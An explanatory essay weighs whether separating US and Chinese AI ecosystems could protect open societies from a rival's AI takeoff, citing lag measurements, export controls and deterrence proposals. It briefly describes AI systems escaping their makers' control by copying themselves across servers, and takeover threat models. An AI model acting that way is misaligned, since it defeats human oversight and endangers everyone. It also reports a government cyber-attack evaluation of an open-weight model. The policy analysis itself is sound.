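# Whether a firewall between AI ecosystems can preserve open societies against an AI takeoff in a country with different values

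## What a firewall between AI ecosystems would have to stop

An AI ecosystem is the set of chips, data centres, models, data, researchers, firms and users that depend on one another within a country or bloc of countries. A firewall between two ecosystems is the set of legal and technical barriers that stop things passing between them in either direction. Some people in the United States and allied countries argue that a firewall could protect open societies if a rival with different values, usually China, moved far ahead in AI. Others doubt that anyone could build one, or think it would leave the people behind it poorer and no safer.

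The argument is urgent because of a possible takeoff, in which AI systems would do more and more of the research behind their successors, so that capabilities and perhaps economic output would grow faster and faster. Nobody knows whether a takeoff will happen or how fast it would be. Capabilities could also advance rapidly inside a few laboratories long before the wider economy changed. Other countries might then face the takeoff first as a military or intelligence problem, and only later as a large influx of cheap goods and services.

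An open society is one with free expression, a government that citizens can contest and replace, and legal limits on what the state may do. In *The Middle Kingdom Vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), Berggruen and Gardels wrote that Beijing treats AI as something to harness through central control for the sake of stability, while the Western ideal is a widely distributed technology that enlarges personal liberty. They cited rules from China's internet regulator under which AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values" and must not undermine national unity. They concede that the Western side of this contrast is an ideal. A firewall addresses only harm from outside, and an open society can also damage itself with AI that it built at home.

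Outward controls keep a country's own chips, models and know-how from reaching a rival. The main example is the American limits on exports of advanced chips. Inward controls keep out a rival's models, services and influence, as the University System of Georgia tried to do when it put the Chinese model DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications. China also builds barriers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Alvin Graylin points out that China requires its companies to seek approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 processors, even though Washington now permits the sale.

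Decoupling, the broader term, means any reduction of technological and economic exchange between two countries. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in 2025, say it involves fewer joint projects, less reliance on the other side's technology, and diverging technical paths. Full decoupling would end this exchange entirely, while partial decoupling restricts only chosen goods or fields. The students consider full separation of the two economies barely feasible. Samsung, for instance, assembles phones in Vietnam, but the capacitors inside still come from China. In AI, they find that China relies on American work in basic techniques and the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in robotics. A complete firewall around AI would therefore fully separate the two AI ecosystems while only partially decoupling the two economies.

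### The layers of an AI ecosystem

Chips are the bottom layer. Finished processors, chipmaking machines and chip design software all cross borders by sale or smuggling. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Foreign suppliers therefore still had most of that market.

At the level of data centres, compute (the processing power used to train and run models) can cross between ecosystems without any chips moving. A Chinese laboratory can rent processors in a third country and use them remotely, and Chan lists such overseas access among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have kept close to American ones.

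Models can cross a firewall as weights or as outputs. Weights are the trained parameters that make up a model, stored in a file that a spy can steal. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for anyone to download, run and modify. Outputs cross whenever a model answers a foreign user, and a laboratory can collect them in bulk to train its own model, which is called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported distillation campaigns, some run through scattered accounts that hide who is collecting the outputs.

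Data crosses between AI ecosystems as specialised training sets and practice environments, and as the questions and documents that users type into a foreign service. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how a follower can often get training sets and practice environments more cheaply than the laboratory that used them first. People carry know-how with them when they change jobs, and spread it in papers and at conferences. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

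Applications, the finished products and services, are at the top. A domestic company's application can use a foreign model without users noticing. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, presented a coding model as its own, but it turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI.

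### Six channels of harm

A takeoff in one country could harm an open society elsewhere in at least six ways. The table shows whether control in each of the two directions could block each harm if enforcement were perfect, so a "yes" means only that the barrier could work in principle.

| Channel | How the harm would arrive | Could outward controls block it? | Could inward controls block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
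| Military coercion | The rival gains weapons, intelligence or cyberattacks that others cannot resist | Yes, if they prevent or slow the takeoff | No |
| Economic eclipse | The rival's economy outgrows the bloc's until the rival can dictate terms | Yes, if they prevent or slow the takeoff | No |
| Dependence on the rival's systems | Firms and public bodies come to need technology that the rival can alter or withhold | No | Yes |
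| Influence through its models | Users absorb norms and omissions built into foreign models | No | Yes |
| Pressure to imitate its methods | The open society takes up surveillance, secrecy or central command in order to keep pace | No | No |
| AI systems that escape their makers' control | A system acts on its own across networks, beyond the reach of any government | No, once the system exists | No |

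Military coercion and economic eclipse both come from the rival's strength at home. In the extreme, they merge into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Outward controls could prevent this only to the extent that the rival's takeoff depends on chips, models or ideas that it gets from the other bloc and cannot produce itself.

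Inward controls do not affect military power. Cyberattacks are a better test of these controls because AI models can carry them out. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to attack a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test fell short of a real break-in. But an attacker can run an open-weight model from anywhere, so a ban on its use inside the bloc would restrict users there without stopping the attacker.

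Dependence and influence, by contrast, require customers. By Graylin's count, Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than 700 million times and have more than 180,000 derivatives. A bloc that kept such models out would close both channels, whatever happened in the rival's laboratories. How much harm dependence could do varies with how a model is supplied. The provider of an online service can change it or cut it off overnight. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a downloaded model stays the same and sends no data back to its developer. Its users therefore depend on the developer only for new versions.

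The pressure to imitate arises inside the open society. Berggruen and Gardels asked whether the West could match China's cohesion when Western societies are united mainly by their freedom to differ. A government that feared the West could not might adopt its rival's tools. Outward controls could in theory ease that fear by keeping the rival behind, but Qian gives a reason to doubt this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models trailing American ones, yet people in Washington kept saying China was about to catch up, and nobody she asked there could say how large a lead would be enough.

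Outward controls could at best stop one country from building a system that escapes its makers, and the country behind the wall might build one itself. A licence requirement would not stop a program that copies itself from server to server. The two governments' interests are closer on this channel than on the other five; Graylin counts runaway AI among the catastrophes that both want to avoid.

### How far apart the two frontiers are

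A Chinese takeoff would start from behind. Most careful measurements from 2026 put China's best models roughly four to eight months behind the American frontier (the most capable models at a given time), with the later measurements mostly at six or seven. Published claims range from two to nine months, in large part because analysts count different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how much time had passed since the leading American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months on models released up to December 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023,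 which no Chinese model overtook until May 2024.

For 2026, the nearest equivalent is a comparison of open-weight with closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by four months on average between January and late May 2026. This test was more forgiving, so the four-month figure may overstate how quickly open models are catching up. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress on Epoch AI's trend line, where the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI also warns that four months may be too low, because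 open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model from February. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model from the previous November. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and few simulated networks. It says that nobody should infer other capabilities from either kind of test.

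Graylin gives the shortest lag, "roughly two to three months". He attributes it to recent market data but does not explain the method. He also cites usage rankings and prices, and says that new Chinese models score within a few per cent of American ones at launch. Popularity and price matter a great deal for the spread of a technology, but they do not measure what a model can do at its best.

An April 2026 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, an arm of the US government, suggests that such short lags come from the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. As a US government body, CAISI has an interest in the result, but it fixed its set of tests before it saw results and reproduced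 one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on three sets of competition mathematics, but on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

When every good model scores near the top of a test, the scores bunch together. The gap of "around 3 percent" that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October is a difference in scores. It is consistent with a lag of half a year, because three points on an easy test can correspond to many months of development. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and similarly concluded that the public ones understate the distance between open and closed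 models by almost a factor of two.

The measured lag also depends on where the count starts. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier barely moved between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. A Chinese model matched GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's method gives a lag of five months, because it counts from the last day on which no American model was better than the Chinese one.

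The newest estimates are in the upper part of the range. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates six and a half months across dozens of tests. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took hold. These sources use different tests, so they do not establish that the gap is widening, but they make two or three months hard to defend as an estimate of the overall capability gap.

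Even an agreed lag in months would not show how much capabilities improved in that time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index only 3.4 months after the first closed model did, but the best American model had already reached 60 by then. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the Chinese model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28 or 29.

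China's position also depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. The difference, about seven months, is a rough bound on what perfect outward controls might add to the lead, and it comes from a single analysis. A takeoff would also change how much capability each month of lead represents. Seven months of progress at the recent pace is about eight points on Epoch AI's index, and at three times that pace it would be about 24. By then, the leading laboratory might also be keeping its best models for its own research, where outsiders could not test them.

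## The argument that separation protects open societies

No single text makes the whole case for a firewall. Executives, officials and think-tank scholars each defend parts of it, usually in support of something narrower, such as limits on chip exports. In its strongest form the case runs:

1. Advanced AI will mediate much of daily life, and the countries with the best AI will hold much of the world's military and economic power.
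2. The values of the people and governments that make AI systems shape what those systems do.
3. An authoritarian state that went through a takeoff would use its new power to extend its norms abroad.
4. Exchange with open societies speeds up that takeoff and gives the resulting products a way in.
5. Therefore, open societies become safer by separating their AI ecosystem from the authoritarian one.

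The first four claims have prominent defenders. The conclusion, if read as a call for complete separation, is largely a reconstruction. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, reports that some American strategists, several of them close to President Trump, want a sharp or even complete decoupling from the Chinese economy. He disagrees with them, and they are talking about trade in general. Writers who focus on AI nearly always propose less than complete separation.

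### Who holds each premise

The argument starts from the premise that AI will affect both daily life and national power. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, stresses daily life, and expects AI to shape people's health, their finances and the way their children learn. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stresses power. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million members, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drone manufacture. He writes that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

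Drexel and Anthropic also mean different things when they say that makers' values matter. Drexel means norms inside the technology itself, which he calls encoded values. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the looser claim that the political system in which the most advanced AI arises will shape the rules for developing and using it. That could be true even if a Chinese and an American model gave identical answers, because the two governments would still use them differently. Chinese regulation targets the models as well as their uses. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite the legal scholar Ge Chen, who interprets China's rules on training data as a requirement to leave out whatever the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. Only tests of the models can show how much these rules still affect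 a product run abroad.

The claim that a rival would use technology to impose its norms on other countries has less support. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues mostly from capability. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled the country of geniuses and nobody else had anything equal. He adds that AI would let a government repress its own people without human enforcers, so the worst outcome is a global totalitarian dictatorship. As evidence of intent, Anthropic and Drexel cite Chinese exports of surveillance technology, which help other autocracies stifle dissent. These sales show that Beijing will supply tools of repression to governments that want them, but they are weaker evidence that it would impose its norms on an unwilling democracy.

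Beijing rejects Amodei's September 2026 claim that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that "fearmongering" would only disrupt global governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also reports an essay by a senior Chinese security official, who accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Each side fears what the other would do with a lead. A defender of the premise can reply that intentions change, and that a country facing overwhelming power cannot safely rely on them.

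Anthropic gives the most detailed account of exchange between the American and Chinese ecosystems. It says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, but that they have also stayed close to the American frontier by using American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, made a similar case to Congress about legal trade, warning that sales of Nvidia's H200 chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026).

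The other half of that premise, that exchange lets in the rival's products, appears in Anthropic's scenario of how things might go wrong by 2028. In that scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through lower-cost markets, where they run second-tier models that are cheap and good enough, and the Chinese government has gained influence over the customers. But norms can also spread through international rules, which a ban on Chinese models would not prevent. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama worry about China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing hopes to shape those rules. They propose competing rules based on free expression, and warn that democracies are themselves drifting towards restrictions on speech.

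### Denial, exclusion and mutual isolation

"Separation" covers three policies. Denial uses outward controls to slow the rival's takeoff. Exclusion uses inward controls to keep the rival's systems away from the bloc's own users. Under mutual isolation, each side develops its own AI apart from the other. The policies rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

| Version | What must be true for it to work | What it can do without |
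|---|---|---|
| Denial | The rival's takeoff depends on imports or know-how that it cannot soon replace | Any claim about values inside models |
| Exclusion | The rival's systems carry harmful norms, or make their users dependent | A takeoff, since a cheap and middling model could do this harm |
| Mutual isolation | Neither side has both the power and the will to coerce the other | Any claim that exchange speeds the rival up |

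Denial has the most advocates. Fedasiuk (2026) takes a typical position in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, arguing that the United States should export advanced computing power to the world, but not to China. Exclusion exists mainly as scattered bans, like the one on DeepSeek in Georgia's public universities. Proposals for mutual isolation are hard to find. McFaul argues against it because he thinks AI develops better with some contact between American and Chinese researchers than in two wholly disconnected blocs.

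Mutual isolation also fits badly with the rest of the argument. If an authoritarian state would use a takeoff to extend its norms, then leaving it to develop undisturbed is dangerous. Someone who thinks the state would not try to extend them can recommend isolation, but has given up much of the reason for wanting a firewall. The one coherent position in between is that the rival does not want to dominate anyone but its products would spread its norms through ordinary commerce, and a bloc that believed this would need only exclusion.

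Amodei objects on moral grounds to a world divided into separate AI ecosystems. Even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to help it resist. He compares the result to the rival superstates of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A successful firewall could therefore leave more than a billion people exposed to this kind of repression, though that does not refute an argument concerned only with the safety of open societies.

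Denial and isolation conflict in practice too, because export controls hurt China only as long as it depends on foreign chips and machines. Each new restriction gives it another reason to make its own. McFaul thinks this dependence also helps keep the peace, because China would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it could do without the American economy. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

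Amodei's answer depends on timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he estimates that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If he is right, the United States should use its leverage now, while it still has it. But if powerful AI takes 15 years to arrive, the same policy might by then have made China independent of foreign suppliers.

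Denial and exclusion sometimes reinforce each other. Anthropic's paper describes a China that can sell its older chips abroad because smuggled, licensed and rented American ones help to serve its home market. If the United States withheld those, Chinese companies would have fewer chips to export, so denial would also help keep Chinese chips out of third countries. However, denial would require those countries to stop selling to China or hosting its computing, and exclusion would require them to stop buying from it as well. McFaul expects developing countries to refuse any division of the world into two economic blocs, especially if Washington has nothing comparable to offer them.

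### Drexel's contest over encoded values

Drexel takes a moral approach, distinguishing three ideas about how the US-China rivalry will determine the character of AI. He complains that people in Washington usually hold one of them without realizing it.

Drexel calls the most common idea breakaway dominance. A country with a decisive technical lead gains power over the others, and its values follow, as British law, language and institutions spread with steam engines and mechanised looms. Anyone who believes this can ignore values and concentrate on speed. In the encoded-values model, designers put norms into a technology, deliberately or without thinking. Drexel's ancient example is the Roman aqueduct, which he says served public fountains first, then public baths, and private homes last. His remaining model, emergent control regimes, covers the rules and institutions that rivals build over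 time around a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear weapons with test bans, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Drexel sees some truth in all three but thinks breakaway dominance gets far too much attention. He points out that Chinese laboratories trail by only months and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. He also thinks a takeoff is unlikely to produce a dominant power, arguing that even many optimistic researchers have come to doubt it. That argument has become weaker since June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. This is one executive's account, and he has a stake in the matter, but he sees the process up close.

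Because AI systems encode values, Drexel proposes a two-part programme, which he calls vision and will. A presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI, modelled on George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, would develop the vision. Will means working with allies to spread American systems abroad, and stopping American companies from helping China in ways that undermine the vision. He says that American firms are strengthening China's AI ecosystem in sensitive fields such as biotechnology with little oversight. He wants the government to curb this because he believes that earlier limits on American companies' support would at least have slowed Beijing's construction of a censored and surveilled internet.

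Drexel's proposals fall some way short of a full firewall. He wants to restrict what American companies contribute to China, but not to ban Chinese models at home. He would rather the United States outcompete them with partners such as India, and he wants Washington to lead negotiations on issues such as autonomous weapons and AI-assisted gene editing. He also has doubts about a takeoff, which makes him hard to cite in support of a firewall against one. His work does support the claim that a rival's norms could spread through cheap products without either country dominating the other.

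Drexel's history of the internet also gives a reason not to exclude Chinese AI, though he does not pursue it. American engineers built the network on libertarian principles, and China turned it into an instrument of control. The country that receives a technology can therefore override the values of the country that made it, so open societies might be able to retrain or restrict a Chinese model instead of refusing it. Drexel concludes that technology does not preserve values by itself, which is a reason to keep working on American AI and to doubt that Chinese AI must carry China's values into other countries.

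### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei first proposed his coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI might do. A group of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the technology's benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually its most determined opponents would be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain.

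Amodei called this an "entente" strategy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, attributes the name to Amodei and the RAND Corporation in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, and says that other people privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China". He rejects it as contrary to America's own security interests.

In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* argued more bluntly for denial, saying that democracies should sell the Chinese Communist Party no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Amodei called this perhaps the most important single action available, because each generation of AI can help to design the next, and whoever leads when this begins may gain a permanent lead. He also gave more space to the danger that democracies might turn AI on their own citizens. He wanted them to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more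 like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. These limits partly answer the fear that an open society will imitate its rival to keep up.

By June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* had set out terms of membership for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, help to defend one another, and renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally the whole world. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as democracies "walling themselves off from autocracies", which is fair as far as the supply chain goes. But unlike a permanent firewall between two ecosystems, the barrier would also be meant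 to give excluded countries a reason to change their conduct, since those that did could join.

A larger change came in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of Amodei's plan to slow AI development. In January he had described himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. The essay kept the restrictions, asking Washington to act against chip smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that Amodei wanted democracies to prevent unauthorised distillation and to keep a lead "as large as possible". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he summarised his position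 as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

In 2024 the bargain with the rival came after the coalition had made competition hopeless. In the later essays, some of the bargaining has to happen during the contest, because AI that escapes control would endanger both sides. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, addressed only the restrictions and called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS.

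Anthropic's May paper sets a lead of 12 to 24 months as the policy's goal. It too stops short of a full firewall. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and wants to sell American AI around the world. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only within a narrow group of autocracies because they have lost the rest of the market to better products, without any government needing to ban them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that outcome because cheap Chinese models, according to NDTV, threaten its market share. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who do not share that interest.

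### Aschenbrenner and the need to be first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an especially urgent case for leading in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argued that the first country to do this would soon have weapons no rival could counter, and that a lead of even a year or two could be decisive. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much newer technology destroyed the Iraqi army with few losses of its own.

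He cared more about security at the laboratories than about trade. He thought China could build data centres on a huge scale and steal the algorithms and model weights, because American companies guarded them so badly. He also thought a narrow lead would be dangerous because both sides would have to rush through the period in which mistakes with AI could be fatal. With a comfortable lead, the free world could slow down for a few months and make its systems safe. He therefore wanted much stricter protection against espionage, the largest data centres on American or allied soil, and eventually a government-led project with close democratic partners.

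These controls all restrict what flows out, and the argument for them does not depend on whether citizens of democracies use Chinese models. Aschenbrenner wanted the barriers to protect the American lead only until a deal with China became possible. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China joined a system to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

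### If the takeoff happens anyway

The conclusion does not follow directly from the fourth premise. If exchange speeds up a rival's takeoff, ending the exchange would delay it, but a delay makes an open society safer only if it uses the time well, for example to build more powerful AI of its own, prepare its defences or reach an agreement. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments both depend on the democracies developing powerful AI first, which makes denial a way of winning a race. A bloc that sealed itself off and then fell behind would gain little from the separation.

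The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a rival's takeoff relies on exchange heavily enough for separation to change who is ahead when it matters. Even if Chinese laboratories could not closely follow American work, ChinaTalk expects a lag of 13 to 14 months, which would barely reach the bottom of the range that Anthropic wants. That lag might be decisive if a takeoff began in the United States during those months and ran quickly. It would matter much less if Chinese researchers found their own way to automate AI research, because separation would then only delay a Chinese takeoff.

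If the takeoff happened in China anyway, denial would have failed at its main task, although controls on some scarce component might still slow the building of data centres. Exclusion could still limit foreign influence and dependence, but the premises that made it seem necessary would also make it much harder to maintain. The more power a takeoff gives, and the readier the rival is to use it, the more easily the rival could compel other countries to admit its systems. It might not need threats. If its laboratories had a cure for a common cancer and would supply it only through their own AI service, few elected governments could refuse that service for long.

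A firewall is therefore most useful against a takeoff of moderate strength, one that transforms products and services but does not let the rival overpower a well-armed country. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, gives some reasons to expect a takeoff to be limited in this way. He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would suddenly matter so little. If he is right, an open society could probably survive a rival's takeoff and shut out the products it disliked, and the fear of conquest that drives the case for denial is exaggerated. Bauschard also doubts that the United States could be sure of controlling its own AI if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those other factors.

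Amodei argues that defences such as drones to counter drones, better cybersecurity and some way of making people resistant to propaganda would work only for a country with "comparably powerful AI". If he is right, a firewall cannot protect an open society that has fallen far behind in AI. It could at most supplement AI that the bloc had already built for its own defence.

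## The arguments for relying on something else

Many critics of a firewall agree that a takeoff in a hostile country could be dangerous, but they would rely on other defences. Some would seek a lead in AI. Others would threaten sabotage, win customers around the world, negotiate limits, or strengthen checks on power at home. A government can combine several of these, though some conflict. For instance, a threat of sabotage works only against data centres that are still vulnerable, while a country that wants to lead will try to make its own invulnerable.

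### Staying ahead

If only comparably powerful AI can defend a country, as Amodei claims, a bloc should protect its lead and judge each barrier by how much it adds to that lead. American administrations of both parties have followed some version of this rule. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Biden administration saw AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win. It tried to delay Chinese frontier models, partly through the Diffusion Rule, a since-rescinded limit on chip exports to most of the world. Trump's officials think someone can win, and their AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", promises the winner "a new golden age of human flourishing".

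How long a firewall would last depends on whether the AI race can be won. If the race has no end, the leader has to maintain its barriers indefinitely. Werbach points out that if someone can win and then dominate the world, the split between the American and Chinese ecosystems is only temporary.

The best argument for leading is that progress could compound. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". If the leader's research sped up tenfold while its rival was seven months behind, the leader would make nearly six years of progress at the old pace before the rival reached the same point. Each extra month of delay for the rival would add ten months to that gap, so people who want a lead usually favour export controls as well.

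A bloc that cared only about its lead would have less reason to favour a complete firewall, which would also keep out Chinese researchers. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Graylin says that American restrictions on Chinese students helped DeepSeek, because it could hire top graduates who might otherwise have gone to the United States. He gives no figures, but his explanation is plausible. Such a bloc would recruit the best of these graduates and accept some risk of espionage. It would also drop any barrier that slowed both sides equally, even one that made its citizens less dependent on the rival's products.

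Being first may be worth less than these arguments assume. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, measures success as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex technological systems. Jackson argues that in plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later because it coped better with failures. This would not apply if the first country to automate AI research gained power over all the others, because they would then have no chance to pull ahead.

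Racing could also cause the conflict that a lead is supposed to prevent. The more convincingly one side claims that its lead will be decisive, the more reason the other has to attack before it is too late. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They concluded that it would threaten international stability more than the nuclear arms race did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. Such a race would also make great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

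### Threatening to sabotage a takeoff

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn this motive for attack into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

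The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way. They cannot rely on promises. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

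Rivals also have the means to stop a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A government considering such a bid would know this and expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. It might then decide not to try, or might accept inspections if its rivals did the same.

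Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the gravest threats for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. AI that only assists researchers would not count. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the sabotage could range from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. By escalating one step at a time, a state could show how seriously it took the danger and how much further it would go. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

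Deterrence has a clear advantage over a firewall because it acts on the takeoff itself. It does not depend on where the rival got its chips or whether anyone abroad uses its models, so it could still work after export controls had failed. But separation would make deterrence harder. A state cannot threaten to cut off supplies that it already withholds. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to verify the location of chips, which would be difficult if a rival made its own chips inside a closed ecosystem.

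The threat works only if each government knows what the other's laboratories are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for it and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government committed to attacking before its rival gains dominance has less time to check whether an alarm is false.

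Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival. A government loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push such a government towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on defences. This is a weaker claim than that MAIM would prevent a takeoff. However, the comparison between halting and sabotage leaves out the most extreme form of escalation, missile strikes on the government's territory, which would do it much more harm than losing its AI programme.

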